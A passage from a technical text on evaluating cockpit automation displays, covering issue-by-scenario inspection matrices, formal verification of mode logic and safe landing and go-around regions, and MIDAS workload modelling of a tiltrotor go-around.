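Billman and colleagues adapted the method for flight decks in two ways. Their reviewers inspect scenarios rather than bare tasks, and they organise the inspection by issue as well as by scenario. They work as follows:

1. Choose the scenarios, including some in which the device affects other work or is affected by it.
2. Choose the issues to look for.
3. Draw up a matrix with a row for each issue and a column for each scenario. Add a column for summing up each issue, and a row for comments that fit none of them.
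4. Take one scenario at a time and look for every issue in it. Then take one issue at a time and follow it across the scenarios.
5. Summarise each issue in its last column.

For step 2, a team can draw on the 40 issues listed in *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019). They range from whether a pilot can reach a control to whether two pilots share an understanding of the situation, and include mode behaviour and the visibility of automation. Forty issues and ten scenarios would make 400 cells, which is why Billman and colleagues recommend strategic rather than exhaustive coverage. A team can split an issue into finer ones where it suspects trouble and use broad headings elsewhere.

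Inspecting in both directions takes longer, but the second pass can catch what the first missed. A reviewer following a single scenario gets absorbed in the story and may accept each oddity as it comes. When the same reviewer follows "hard to see" across all the scenarios, an oddity that seemed minor the first time may appear in every column.

The reviewers can also put a number in each cell for how serious they expect the problem to be. The row totals then roughly rank the issues, and the column totals show which scenarios would be most informative to test later with pilots. These totals are useful for planning but can mislead as a measure of safety, because three trivial problems can add up to the same number as one that could crash an aircraft.

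### Who should do the inspecting

The original walkthrough was for the software's own developers, partly because user-interface specialists were scarce. Billman and colleagues want the main inspector to be someone who knows both aviation and human factors but had no part in the design, because people who see a problem every day stop seeing it as a problem. For example, an engineer who has spent a year with the mode logic knows that V/S (vertical speed) can appear when a pilot sets an altitude too late, and may not notice that nothing on the screen explains why.

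They also recommend more than one inspector, preferably with different backgrounds, and say that using three often uncovers many more problems. A single inspector is still much better than none.

Outsiders don't know the mode logic and may misread the documents, so the designers should be in the room to explain what the automation does at each step. The Usability BoK's ground rules bar designers from defending the design during a walkthrough, and the facilitator notes any breach. In practice, explaining a design is hard to separate from defending it. One way to keep the two apart is to have the inspectors write down what they think the display means before any designer speaks.

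### A worked matrix

This example uses an invented display for a twinjet whose automation follows the same rules as in the go-around script. Three codes across the top of the main screen show the thrust, vertical and lateral modes, and a box surrounds each new code for ten seconds. The altitude set on the panel appears in blue above the altitude scale. The display shows nothing else about the automation.

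The team picks three scenarios. The first is a standard go-around along the published route to 4,000 feet. In the second, version B of the script, the pilot monitoring sets the controller's lower limit too late. In the third, as on the A319, the crew selects TOGA with the flaps retracted and the autopilot on, and the approach modes stay engaged.

A human factors specialist, an airline pilot and an engineer from another project each fill in their own copy, and then the three agree on a joint one. Scores run from 0 (no concern) to 3 (a problem that could leave a crew on the wrong flight path without knowing it).

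| Issue | Standard go-around | Limit set late | TOGA with flaps retracted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information is missing | 0 | 2: no reason shown for the loss of OP CLB (open climb) | 3: nothing shows that the flaps are blocking the go-around modes | 5 |
| Information is hard to see | 1: the codes are small | 2: the box around V/S may disappear while the pilot monitoring is still looking at the panel | 2: LOC and G/S haven't changed, so they get no box | 5 |
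| Labels are unclear | 1: "SRS" doesn't suggest holding a speed | 1: V/S looks the same whether or not a pilot chose it | 2: LVR CLB flashes, as it does in a routine climb | 4 |
| No support for projecting future events | 1: no sign of when the level-off will begin | 3: 2,500 ft looks like a target, but the aircraft is climbing away from it | 2: full thrust suggests a climb, G/S a descent | 6 |
| No help in weighing alternatives | 0 | 2: no sign of which mode would bring the aircraft back down | 2: no sign of whether to disconnect the autopilot or extend the flaps | 4 |
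| Comments | None | The controller can't see the panel setting | The aircraft may be too fast to extend the flaps | |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 11 | 24 |

The second column of scores mostly describes one event, in which the guidance drops OP CLB and the crew can't see why, may not notice that it happened, and gets no hint of how to recover. The row for future events shows a broader problem, since even in the standard go-around the display never indicates when the next mode change will come.

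The inspectors disagree about the label SRS. The specialist thinks it is obscure, but the pilot says everyone who flies the type knows it, so the specialist's concern may be a false alarm. They could settle the question in an afternoon by asking a few pilots what SRS means.

The team decides to address the 3 in the row for future events first. The engineers propose that the selected altitude turn from blue to amber whenever the active mode will not level the aircraft off at that altitude. The inspectors check amber against the rules on alert colours, which they can do from documents alone, and then go through all three scenarios again.

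The change helps when the pilot monitoring sets the limit late. The 2,500 turns amber as soon as the pilot sets it, and the score falls from 3 to 1. The score stays above 0 because the display still doesn't show where the climb will end. The change doesn't help in the 38 seconds before the pilot sets the limit, when 4,000 is correctly blue because the guidance is heading there and nobody has entered the controller's limit.

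The trouble appears in the standard go-around scenario, before the go-around begins. The crew has set 4,000 feet on the panel in case it has to go around, while the guidance follows the glideslope down to the runway. The guidance won't level off at 4,000 feet in that mode, so the number is amber on every normal approach, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

The engineers add a condition that keeps the number blue while an approach mode is active, unless the thrust levers are at TOGA. On the next pass, the number stays blue throughout the standard go-around. In the flaps scenario, it now turns amber as soon as the crew pushes the levers forward, an effect nobody had planned. The amber number warns the crew that the aircraft won't climb to 4,000 and level off, so the score for future events falls from 2 to 1. The score for missing information stays at 3 because the display still shows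 nothing about the flaps.

The condition also doesn't cover the hazy-morning approach that Norden describes, in which the captain stopped the levers one notch short of TOGA. His display would have stayed blue, so that approach should become a fourth column. The team would have missed both the amber approaches and the help in the flaps scenario if it had repeated only the scenario that prompted the change.

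### What other inspection methods add

A matrix contains only the issues people put in it, and Billman and colleagues describe four other methods that can supply more. In heuristic evaluation, inspectors compare the interface with a short list of general principles. They usually use Jakob Nielsen's ten from 1994, which include visibility of system status, error prevention, and recognition rather than recall. The inspectors need no script, so they can do this while the scenarios are still in draft. On the invented display, an inspector applying "recognition rather than recall" would quickly notice that the controller's limit exists only in the pilots' memory until someone sets it. Billman and colleagues doubt that the method is the most effective for complex technical systems, because the principles are so general.

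Wiggins, Cox and Patterson published another list, the cognitive performance indicators, in 2010. Its eleven items come from research on how experts make decisions at work and include transparency, enabling anticipation, and historic information. Checking for historic information reveals a problem that the matrix missed. When V/S replaces OP CLB, the old code leaves no trace, so a pilot who looks up 15 seconds later can't tell that the climb mode has gone. The items are more abstract than Nielsen's, and inspectors need more preparation to use them. They are probably worth that effort when the display is meant to help pilots judge a situation as well as read values.

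Both lists direct attention to what is on the screen. In information requirements analysis, the analyst starts from the work and derives what people need to know to do it, including quantities that aren't displayed. When the controller limits the climb to 2,500 feet, the aircraft is at 500 feet and climbing at 3,600 feet a minute, so the crew has about 33 seconds to enter the limit on the panel and have it take effect. The invented display shows the altitude and the rate of climb, but the pilots must do the division themselves. An analyst who had listed "time until the limit" as a requirement would see at once that it was missing. The method is most useful for a new function, when experience hasn't yet shown what crews lack.

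The last method assesses how well the interface prompts each action. Sherry and colleagues divide a pilot's interaction with the automation into five steps: reformulate the task in terms the automation accepts, access the right page or panel, format the data, insert it, then verify and monitor the result. The method was first called RAFIV, after the initials of these steps, and its successor is the Human-Computer Interaction Process Analysis (HCIPA). An analyst judges how clearly the interface cues each action, and software combines the judgements into a score for the whole task.

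Sherry and colleagues illustrate the steps with a pilot who wants to fly a track 20 miles to the right of the planned route. On the Boeing 777, the pilot must type "R20". The field has a label, but nothing on the page shows the format, and no other task uses it. Pilots in service work out the format by trial and error.

In version B of the go-around, the access, format and insert steps are well cued, because the pilot only has to turn a familiar knob. The first step is weak because the aircraft has already passed 2,500 feet, so the pilot has to reframe "stop at 2,500" as "choose a mode that descends", and nothing prompts the pilot to do so. The last step is also weak, since the panel makes the setting look successful. HCIPA would reveal both weaknesses, and it generally suits panels and data entry. It is less useful where the automation changes mode by itself, because it follows sequences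 of actions.

### How much inspectors find

Billman and colleagues present their matrix as a novel proposal, with schematic examples and no trial results. The nearest aviation research concerns pilots' errors rather than their knowledge. Stanton, Harris and colleagues, in *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit*, describe the Human Error Template, which is meant to catch such errors early and provide evidence for certification. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, tested the template and the idea of pooling several methods and analysts. But in version B of the script, the pilot turns the right knob to the right number, and the only error is in what the crew then believes, which a method that predicts wrong actions could miss.

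The best evidence on how many problems inspectors find and miss comes from software. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had four groups evaluate HP-VUE, Hewlett-Packard's graphical interface for the Unix operating system, shortly before its release. Four interface specialists did a heuristic evaluation, relying more on their own experience than on a list. A human factors professional ran a test with six users. One team of three software engineers applied written guidelines, and another team of three used the cognitive walkthrough. Seven raters then judged how severe each problem was.

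| Method | Problems found | In the most severe third | In the least severe third | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic evaluation | 105 | 28 | 52 | 35 |
| Test with users | 31 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| Guidelines | 35 | 12 | 11 | 86 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | 35 | 9 | 10 | 43 |

The walkthrough team found the fewest severe problems. It completed only seven tasks, even though its session was the longest of any group's, and its members called the method tedious and sometimes too detailed. They also found few problems that affect several parts of an interface. Following one issue across many scenarios might help find more of these, though nobody seems to have checked.

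The table doesn't give a fair comparison of the methods, because the people using them differed too. The heuristic evaluators had advanced degrees and years of practice, while the walkthrough team were engineers using an unfamiliar technique on a kind of product it wasn't made for. If anything, the result supports Billman and colleagues' insistence on expert inspectors. It also supports using several inspectors, since none of the four specialists found more than 42 problems alone.

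False alarms are harder to count. Jeffries and colleagues removed five of the walkthrough team's 40 original reports before making their comparison, three because they rested on a misunderstanding of the software and two because nobody could reproduce what they described. That is a rate of one in eight, but it covers only reports that were wrong about the software. A report can describe the software correctly and still predict a difficulty that no user would have. Preliminary ratings suggested that the walkthrough and heuristic groups reported more matters of taste than the other groups did.

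Inspectors also disagree a great deal. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that people who evaluate the same interface with the same method detect markedly different sets of problems. This was true of cognitive walkthroughs, heuristic evaluations and tests in which users think aloud, for experienced evaluators as well as novices, and for severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

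Evaluators also disagree even when they watch real users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems the evaluators reported, 20% were detected by all four and 46% were each detected by only one.

A team that combines its inspectors' lists will therefore collect more real problems and more false ones. Keeping every serious item and noting how many inspectors raised it makes more sense than voting, since a problem that only one inspector in three noticed may be the one that matters. A quick test with pilots can then show which problems are real.

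Some rows of the matrix are more reliable than others. Billman and colleagues think inspection works reasonably well for finding missing information, inconsistent labels and important changes that have no alert, but badly for judging whether a pilot will notice something, because even experts overestimate what people notice. In one experiment they cite, people greatly underestimated how often others would miss a change in front of them. So the finding that nothing on the invented display refers to the flaps is reliable, but the 2 for the box around V/S is little more than a guess and could easily be too low.

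Defenders of inspection accept most of this. Billman and colleagues say that inspection will not find every problem, and that questions of awareness need data from people doing the task. Defenders still favor inspection because changes take little work while the design is still on paper, and early findings help the team decide where to spend its simulator time. The HP-VUE figures give this some support. When Jeffries and colleagues added up the severity ratings, the walkthrough scored 120 points for 43 hours of work, and the test with users scored 133 points for 199 hours. The walkthrough team also had to write down what it assumed users knew. For a flight deck, the training department could use such a list to see what pilots must remember because the display doesn't show it.

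This defence applies to the problems that inspectors find. It gives no reason to treat a 0 in the matrix as a pass, especially in the rows about noticing and predicting. The summary column should therefore record which zeros the inspectors could confirm from the documents and which are only their opinion, so that the zeros based on opinion go on the list for testing with pilots.

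## Proving that the display shows enough

A team can check some of the zeros in the inspectors' matrix mathematically. The team writes exact models of the mode logic and the display. A program then goes through every combination of the two, so nobody has to think of the right scenario first. The program looks for cases where a crew that reads the display correctly would still be wrong about the automation.

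### Running two diagrams together

Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion, an Israeli university, worked out the basic method around 2000. They draw the machine as a state diagram, with a circle for each state and an arrow for each event that changes the state. They draw the display as a second diagram, with a circle for each indication and an arrow for each change a user would expect next. Those expectations come from training and manuals, which is why *Pilot autopilot interaction* analyzes the user's tasks and model of the machine as well as the interface.

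Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*, describe how to compare the diagrams:

1. Sort the states of both diagrams into "specification classes". States that differ in a way that matters to the user, such as safe and unsafe ones, go into different classes.
2. Match the machine's events with the display's events by hand.
3. Start both diagrams in matching states and follow every arrow in both at once, noting each pair of states they reach.
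4. Record a fault wherever the two stop matching.

An invented cruise control with three modes shows what can go wrong. In Off, the driver controls the speed. In Speed, the car holds a set speed, and in Gap, it keeps its distance from a slower car ahead. Each mode is its own class because the driver has to do something different in each. The table lists every arrow in the two diagrams.

| Machine is in | Event | Machine goes to | Display goes to |
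|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver presses the button | Speed | SPEED |
| Speed | Slower car appears ahead | Gap | GAP |
| Speed | Driver brakes | Off | OFF |
| Gap | Road ahead clears | Speed | SPEED |
| Gap | Driver brakes | Off | SPEED |
| Gap | Car slows below 20 mph | Off | (no arrow) |
| Gap | Driver presses the button | (no arrow) | SPEED |

The first four rows match. In the fifth, the driver brakes in Gap and the machine switches off, but the display changes to SPEED. The machine and the display are now in different classes, which is called an error state. A driver who believes the display will release the brake and wait for the car to pick up speed again.

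The sixth row is a blocking state, in which the machine can make a change that the display cannot show. The cruise control switches itself off below 20 mph while the display still shows GAP. In slow traffic, the driver will expect the car to brake when the one in front does.

The last row is an augmented state, in which the display indicates a change that the machine can't make. A prompt beside GAP indicates that pressing the button will return the car to the set speed, but the button does nothing in that mode. A driver pulling out to overtake would expect a burst of acceleration and not get it.

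Anyone can check seven rows by eye, but checking a real autopilot requires a model checker, a program that searches every state the model can reach. When it finds a fault, it prints the steps that led to it, and those steps can be used as the script for a walkthrough. For the blocking state, the script would be to press the button, catch up with a slower car and slow to 19 mph.

In terms of the four questions, an error state means the user will be wrong about what the automation is doing. Blocking and augmented states mean the user will be wrong about what it will do next or what would make it change. None of the three faults concerns why the automation is doing something, so a display can pass this check without giving a reason.

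### Knowing the state now and predicting the next one

A display that showed every internal state of the machine would pass easily, but nobody could use it. A good display merges states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin, in *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, give the example of the word FLARE, which stands for infinitely many flight paths. A pilot who sees that word knows that the aircraft is heading for a smooth touchdown. Heymann and Degani went on to develop a way to compute the smallest display that still passes.

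A designer can merge only so much. Oishi and colleagues require that the user can work out the current state immediately, from the display and the last or next event, and can predict a single next state. They contrast this with a weaker property, in which the user can work out the state eventually, after enough further events. An example is a crew that learns from the altitude warning that the aircraft isn't levelling off.

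When the crew selects TOGA with the flaps retracted, the invented cockpit display from the paper inspection meets one of these requirements and fails the other. Beforehand, the display looks the same whether the flaps are in or out, so the pilot can't use it to predict which modes will follow. Afterwards, a pilot who remembers pushing the levers and still sees G/S has enough information to work out that the go-around modes are not engaged. A model checker would find the prediction problem if the modeller had included the flap condition in the logic.

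### Adding speed and height

State diagrams describe mode logic well, but whether an action is safe also depends on the aircraft's speed and altitude. Engineers call a machine that combines modes with continuous motion a hybrid system. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, cite a 1994 A330 test flight at Toulouse that killed all seven people on board. The aircraft stalled while the pilot was attempting a go-around with a simulated engine failure. They attribute the accident to an unanticipated combination of aircraft and engine dynamics, flight protection logic and confusing indications. A diagram of the modes alone would leave out the aircraft and engine dynamics.

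They explain their method with a driver approaching a traffic light that turns yellow. The light stays yellow for 4 seconds, the intersection is 10 metres long, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, accelerate at 2, and go no faster than 24 metres per second (about 54 mph).

At 24 metres a second, the car covers 36 metres while the driver reacts and another 72 while braking, so it needs 108 metres to stop. It covers 96 metres before the light turns red, so it can clear the intersection only if it was within 86 metres when the light turned yellow. Between 86 and 108 metres, the driver will run a red light whatever they do. At half that speed, the car can stop from 36 metres or accelerate through from 44, so either choice works between those distances.

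The yellow light looks the same in all these cases, so a driver who sees it correctly still doesn't know which actions are available. Oishi and colleagues therefore derive a dashboard display with five messages: continue driving, slow to stop, accelerate, accelerate or brake, and unsafe.

### An automatic landing that may become a go-around

In their 2002 study, Oishi and colleagues asked the same question about a large jet that is landing automatically. The pilot may break off the landing at any moment before touchdown, and they wanted to know whether the display gives the pilot enough information to safely complete the landing or break it off.

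The model has five modes. In each, the aircraft must stay within a flight envelope, a set of limits on its speed and angles. The flight path angle is how steeply the aircraft climbs or descends, and the angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. The speeds below are converted from metres per second.

| Mode | What is happening | Speed (knots) | Flight path angle | Angle of attack |
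|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Engines idle, flaps at 30; the aircraft flattens its descent before touchdown | 108 to 170 | −6° to 0° | −9° to 15° |
| Toga-Max | Full thrust, flaps at 20, landing gear still down | 124 to 190 | −6° to 0° | −8° to 12° |
| Toga-Up | Climbing with the gear up; the autothrottle may reduce thrust | 124 to 190 | 0° to 13.3° | −8° to 12° |
| Altitude | Holding the level-off altitude | 124 to 190 | −0.7° to 0.7° | −8° to 12° |
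| Rollout | On the runway | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled |

At touchdown, the aircraft must also be descending no faster than 1.8 metres a second, to protect the landing gear, and its nose must be no more than 12.9° up, to keep the tail off the runway. The pilot's selection of TOGA is the only change in the model that depends on a human decision. The flaps move from 30 to 20 at the same moment, and the later changes happen when the aircraft starts to climb and when it reaches the set altitude.

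An aircraft can be within these limits and still be unsafe. For example, one that is half a metre above the runway and descending at 6 metres a second can be within every limit for Flare, but it will hit the ground too hard whatever the autopilot does. The study therefore works backwards from the states that break a limit to find the states that lead to them even if the autopilot makes the best possible use of thrust and angle of attack. The safe region is what remains after both sets of states are removed.

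The calculation uses a function J that measures the margin to the nearest limit. J is positive inside the limits and negative outside. Let x be the aircraft's speed, flight path angle and height, let u be the autopilot's choice of thrust and angle of attack, and let f(x, u) be the rate at which x changes. J starts out as the margin at the present moment, and the computer then solves this equation backwards in time:

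∂J/∂t + min[ 0, max over u of (∂J/∂x · f(x, u)) ] = 0

The maximum means that the autopilot always picks the input that best preserves the margin. The minimum with zero means that the margin can shrink but never grow as the calculation goes further back, because an aircraft that is bound to break a limit later is already unsafe. When further steps back change nothing, the states where J is still zero or more form the safe region. The solution also gives the input that the autopilot must apply at the edge of the region to stay inside it. Away from the edge, the autopilot can apply other inputs.

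The study computes one safe region for landing and another for going around. They only partly overlap, and the pilot can safely do either only where they overlap. For example, an aircraft flaring at 115 knots is well within the limits for landing with flaps at 30. If the pilot selects TOGA at that speed, the flaps move to 20, for which the minimum is 124 knots, and the aircraft is outside its limits before the extra thrust takes effect.

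The 2008 paper notes that an aircraft can't complete a landing without entering the region where only landing is safe, so designers can't solve the problem by keeping the aircraft in the overlap all the way down.

### What the landing display leaves out

To compare this result with the display, Oishi and colleagues turn the safe regions back into a state diagram. An aircraft can be inside, on the edge of or outside the safe region for landing, and likewise for going around. That makes nine combinations, so they split Flare into nine states.

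A display with a single FLARE indication and a single arrow from it to the go-around fails this check. If the aircraft is in the overlap when the pilot selects TOGA, it enters a safe go-around. If it is too slow, selecting TOGA under the same indication puts it in an unsafe state while the display shows an ordinary go-around. The machine and the display are then in different classes, which is an error state. This conclusion follows from the study's definitions and is consistent with the team's later work. To the pilot, the automation is unpredictable even though its logic is fixed.

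The missing information is whether a go-around is safe at this moment. Showing speed alone would help only partly, because the safe region also depends on height and flight path angle.

The 2008 paper uses a fuller model and proposes a repair. In the 2002 model, the flaps moved the instant the pilot selected TOGA, whereas in the 2008 model the pilot can change the flaps and raise the gear in either order, before or after the aircraft starts to climb. This makes the region from which a go-around is safe considerably larger, because the pilot can let the aircraft gain speed before moving the flaps to 20. Part of the apparent display problem therefore came from the procedure, and a design team that finds such a fault should ask whether changing the procedure would remove it.

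The fuller model produces a diagram with 111 states. Oishi and colleagues reduce it by merging states that the pilot does not need to distinguish, and propose a display based on the result. In each mode, the display shows the actions that the pilot is presumed or advised to take, and strikes through any that would make the aircraft unsafe. The pilot can therefore largely see what would happen next.

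The strike-through might also be a nuisance. If every landing passes through a region where a go-around is unsafe, TOGA would be struck through a few seconds before every touchdown. The inspectors had a similar problem when their amber altitude appeared on every normal approach. The proof can't show whether pilots would find the strike-through useful or learn to ignore it.

Oishi and colleagues report that they tried the method in a commercial aircraft simulator and correctly predicted problems between the crew and the automation. They don't say how many pilots took part or how many problems the method missed, so the evidence is encouraging but thin.

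### When the pilot and the autopilot both fly

In both landing models, the pilot chooses modes and the autopilot flies the aircraft. *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control* (Matni and Oishi, 2008) models a landing in which the pilot and autopilot can move the aircraft at the same time, as they did at Nagoya.

This makes the backward calculation harder, because it has to assume something about what the pilot will do. The cautious assumption is that the pilot might do anything. But Matni and Oishi point out that if the earlier analysis had treated the pilot this way, it would have recommended never landing, in case the pilot went around at the wrong moment. They run the calculation under three different assumptions instead:

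| Region | What the pilot does | Change to the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Steers the aircraft towards its limits, using up to a quarter of the normal range of input | Minimum over the pilot's input |
| Marginally safe | Leaves the controls alone | Pilot's input set to zero |
| Recoverably safe | Makes exactly the right input | Maximum over the pilot's input |

Each region lies inside the next, so an aircraft leaving the safe region passes through the marginally safe and recoverably safe regions before it becomes unsafe. A display could warn the pilot at each boundary.

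They then run the model through a sequence like the one at Nagoya, in which the automation is flying a go-around while the pilot pushes the nose down. The elevators command a descent of 13.3°, and the autopilot moves the stabiliser towards a climb of 10°. The two roughly offset each other, so the model classes this state as safe. Then the pilot switches to manual control with the stabiliser still set for the climb. At that setting, no state in manual mode is safe. The best available is marginally safe, and only if the pilot leaves the elevators alone. When the pilot decides to go around and pulls up, the aircraft passes through the recoverably safe region into a stall.

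The switch to manual control is the step that removes the safety margin, though a pilot might reasonably regard it as the cautious choice. Matni and Oishi conclude that the crew knew the aircraft was out of trim but did not know how that limited what they could do. By their account, a display that clearly labeled the mode as manual and out of trim would not have been enough, because the crew needed to know how much nose-up input the aircraft could still take.

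The match with the accident is weaker evidence than it looks. The model combines the A300's mode logic with aerodynamic figures from a DC-8, and Matni and Oishi describe the resemblance only as qualitative. They also built the model knowing what had happened. A follow-up, *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, extends the approach to other systems by classifying human input as assisting the automation, neutral, or opposing it.

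### Proof and simulation

According to Matni and Oishi, designers mostly build flight management systems from ad hoc rules that avoid known problems, then look for unknown ones in expensive simulations. Nobody can simulate every starting condition and every input, and a hundred successful simulated go-arounds at 130 knots reveal little about what happens at 118. The backward calculation covers every speed in the model, and a team can do it before there is anything to fly.

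Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu make a similar case in their review of the field, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. The failures that are hardest to foresee, such as the Naples go-around, come from unexpected interactions between parts of a system, and exhaustive search is good at finding those.

This is a good argument for using proof to find faults in the logic, but a much weaker one for concluding that a display which passes is good enough. Oishi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user "can and does process all information displayed", and tests with pilots give plenty of reason to doubt that.

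Version B of the go-around script has a problem that this assumption can hide. The display shows both the selected altitude and the aircraft's current altitude. A pilot who compares them, and remembers the rule for altitudes set too late, can predict what the automation will do. If the modeller includes both numbers and the rule, version B passes the check, even though the inspectors gave it a 3 and it caught out a crew in the BEA's simulator.

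A failed check is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the display gives the same indication before two different outcomes, the crew can't tell from it which will follow, however closely they watch, and the designers can start fixing it without waiting for a trial. If the display passes, the designers know only that a pilot who paid perfect attention and remembered the manuals perfectly could manage.

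The guarantee also holds only for the model. The 2008 landing model leaves out wind and other continuous disturbances. It follows the go-around only to a height of 20 metres and assumes that an aircraft still within its limits at that point will reach its level-off altitude safely. Version B happens far above that height, so the model doesn't cover it. The modeller can also make mistakes, for example when matching the machine's events with the display's by hand, and the proof will then apply to a model that doesn't match the real aircraft.

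Modelling more of the aircraft quickly increases the computation needed. The landing model follows three continuous quantities: speed, flight path angle and height. A grid with 100 points for each has a million points, and every further quantity multiplies that by 100. Oishi and colleagues could do a coarse calculation in under an hour, but finer ones took up to a day on the computers of the time. Faster computers help, but adding a few quantities would cancel the gain. The number of discrete states also grows, because each choice the pilot can make divides the others into more cases.

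Some researchers have tried to make up for these weaknesses by combining methods. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, apply both techniques to an incident on Tarom flight 381, in which the speed protection logic that Airbus then used surprised the crew. Model checking searches the possible combinations, and simulation follows the aircraft and a simulated crew through time. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, by Bolton, Zheng and Kang, adds the probability of human error to the analysis. A conventional proof can establish whether an error could ever cause a problem, but it treats rare and frequent errors alike.

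More recently, engineers have applied the same mathematics to aircraft that land themselves. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) recommends hybrid verification for an autonomous air taxi, whose cameras, path planning and flight controls have to work together. This checks whether the automation itself behaves safely. If a person on the ground supervises the air taxi, somebody still has to check that person's display separately.

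For an ordinary go-around display, a team would do best to start with the mode logic alone, which is small enough to model with the flaps, the thrust levers, the autopilot and the altitude on the panel. That would be enough to catch the A319's problem. The team can add speed and height where the outcome of a pilot's action depends on them, as it does in the last seconds before touchdown. Any indication that the pilot has to compare with another number or a remembered rule should also be tested with pilots, even if the display has passed.

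## Estimating the crew's workload during a go-around

A mathematical check of the display assumes that the pilot reads all of it. A workload model estimates whether the crew has time to do so during a go-around, when they also have other tasks. The analyst gives every task in the script a duration and a difficulty, and a program works out when a simulated pilot could do each one.

*Short Haul Civil Tiltrotor Study in MIDAS* (Atencio and Banda, 1998) estimated the crew's workload during a go-around for an aircraft that existed only as a concept. MIDAS (Man-machine Integration Design and Analysis System) is simulation software from NASA's Ames Research Center. The study is old, but it includes the load of every task and a log of each run, so readers can trace the results.

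### A tiltrotor breaks off its landing

The aircraft is a 40-passenger tiltrotor, which lands like a helicopter and cruises like a propeller aeroplane. It switches between the two by tilting its nacelles, the housings that hold the engines and rotors. Tilting them forward helps the aircraft speed up but makes the nose drop.

The run begins at 1,000 feet, with the aircraft descending along a steep 9° path, which limits noise, towards a city landing pad. The nacelles are at 80°, close to vertical. At about 300 feet the controller orders a go-around because of trouble on the ground. The pilot has to stop the descent, start climbing, press the TO-GA button, bring the nacelles forward to 75°, have the gear raised, and begin a climbing right turn over the centre of the pad. After the turn, the pilot moves the nacelles to 60° and sets a new heading.

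Atencio and Banda compared two ways of moving the nacelles. In the automated version, the TO-GA button changes the displays and moves the nacelles to 75° at 3° a second. Later, one push of a switch moves them to 60°. In the manual version, the button changes only the displays. The pilot moves the nacelles with a thumbwheel, using two pushes to reach 75° and three more to reach 60°, and has to correct the pitch and check the nacelle position while doing so.

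### From script to timeline

To turn this script into a timeline, the analysts:

1. Divided the flight into three segments (the approach, the go-around up to the turn, and the turn itself), then divided each segment into functions and tasks.
2. Gave each task a duration and a load on four channels: visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor (moving the hands). Most of the loads came from an earlier analysis of the Apache Longbow attack helicopter. Where that had no matching task, they used a standard rating table and asked pilots how long the task would take.
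3. Gave each task a priority and noted which hand it needed.
4. Ran the clock. At each moment the program adds up the loads of all the tasks in progress, separately for each channel.

Counting the tasks a pilot has at one moment gives the taskload, but it treats holding a lever and reading a display as equal. The four channels are meant to tell them apart. In the automated run, this is what the pilot is doing 58.8 seconds in, when he or she presses TO-GA:

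| Task | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press TO-GA | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Watch the rate of climb | 5.4 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Hold the thrust lever | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 5.4 | 0 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Share of the 7.0 limit | 77% | 0% | 97% | 69% |

The limit in every channel is 7.0, which leaves the simulated pilot 0.2 of cognitive capacity when the automation changes what it is doing. Checking anything else on a display takes at least 3.7, so the pilot does not have enough left to look at what the automation has changed to.

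When tasks conflict, the program ranks them by priority and puts those already under way first among equals. It then lets the pilot do as many as fit under 7.0 in all four channels, provided a hand is free. The program suspends a task already under way if a more important one displaces it, and postpones a new task that doesn't fit. Listening has above-average priority because the simulated pilot has to hear a message when it comes.

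Both rules apply about a second after the TO-GA press. The pilot is checking the heading (cognitive load 3.7) while holding the thrust lever (1.2), and it is time to call "gear up" (5.3). The total is 10.2, so the program suspends the heading check for 1.2 seconds. A small trim correction (1.0) then comes due, but it would raise the total from 6.5 to 7.5, so the program postpones it.

### What automation saved

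| | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| **From the command to the turn** | | |
| Tasks | 22 | 31 |
| Time taken (about 22.6 s available) | 20.1 s | 26.2 s |
| Tasks suspended | 1 | 4 |
| Tasks postponed | 4 | 4 |
| Peak cognitive load | 97% | 97% |
| **The turn and the new heading** | | |
| Tasks | 26 | 37 |
| Time taken | 26.2 s | 38.6 s |
| Tasks suspended | 1 | 3 |
| Tasks postponed | 2 | 1 |
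| Peak cognitive load | 90% | 90% |

With the automation, the pilot is ready to turn 2.5 seconds before the aircraft reaches the centre of the pad. Without it, the pilot is 3.6 seconds late and must either overshoot or slow down, which adds work. The turn has no fixed deadline, but Atencio and Banda warn that the extra 12.4 seconds could make a manual aircraft miss its altitudes and turning points, and occupy the controller for longer.

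The program never lets a channel go above 7.0, so when a pilot is busier, the results show the pilot acting later. The two versions' equal peaks therefore do not show that they are equally demanding, and the delays are more useful than the peaks for comparing designs.

The first of the four suspensions in the manual version occurs only because Atencio and Banda gave the controller's "go around" a higher cognitive load there (5.3) than in the automated version (4.6), although the words are the same and the nacelles haven't yet moved in either. With equal loads, the automated version would have one suspension and the manual version three. The manual version would still be worse, and just as late, because the task suspended first was a trim correction that didn't delay anything else.

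### What would use up 2.5 seconds

The 22.6 seconds come from geometry. An aircraft 300 feet up on a 9° slope is about 1,900 feet from the pad, and at 50 knots it covers that distance in roughly 22.5 seconds. The study assumes the speed stays at 50 knots. If the aircraft averaged 56 knots over the ground, because of a tailwind or the extra power, there would be no margin left.

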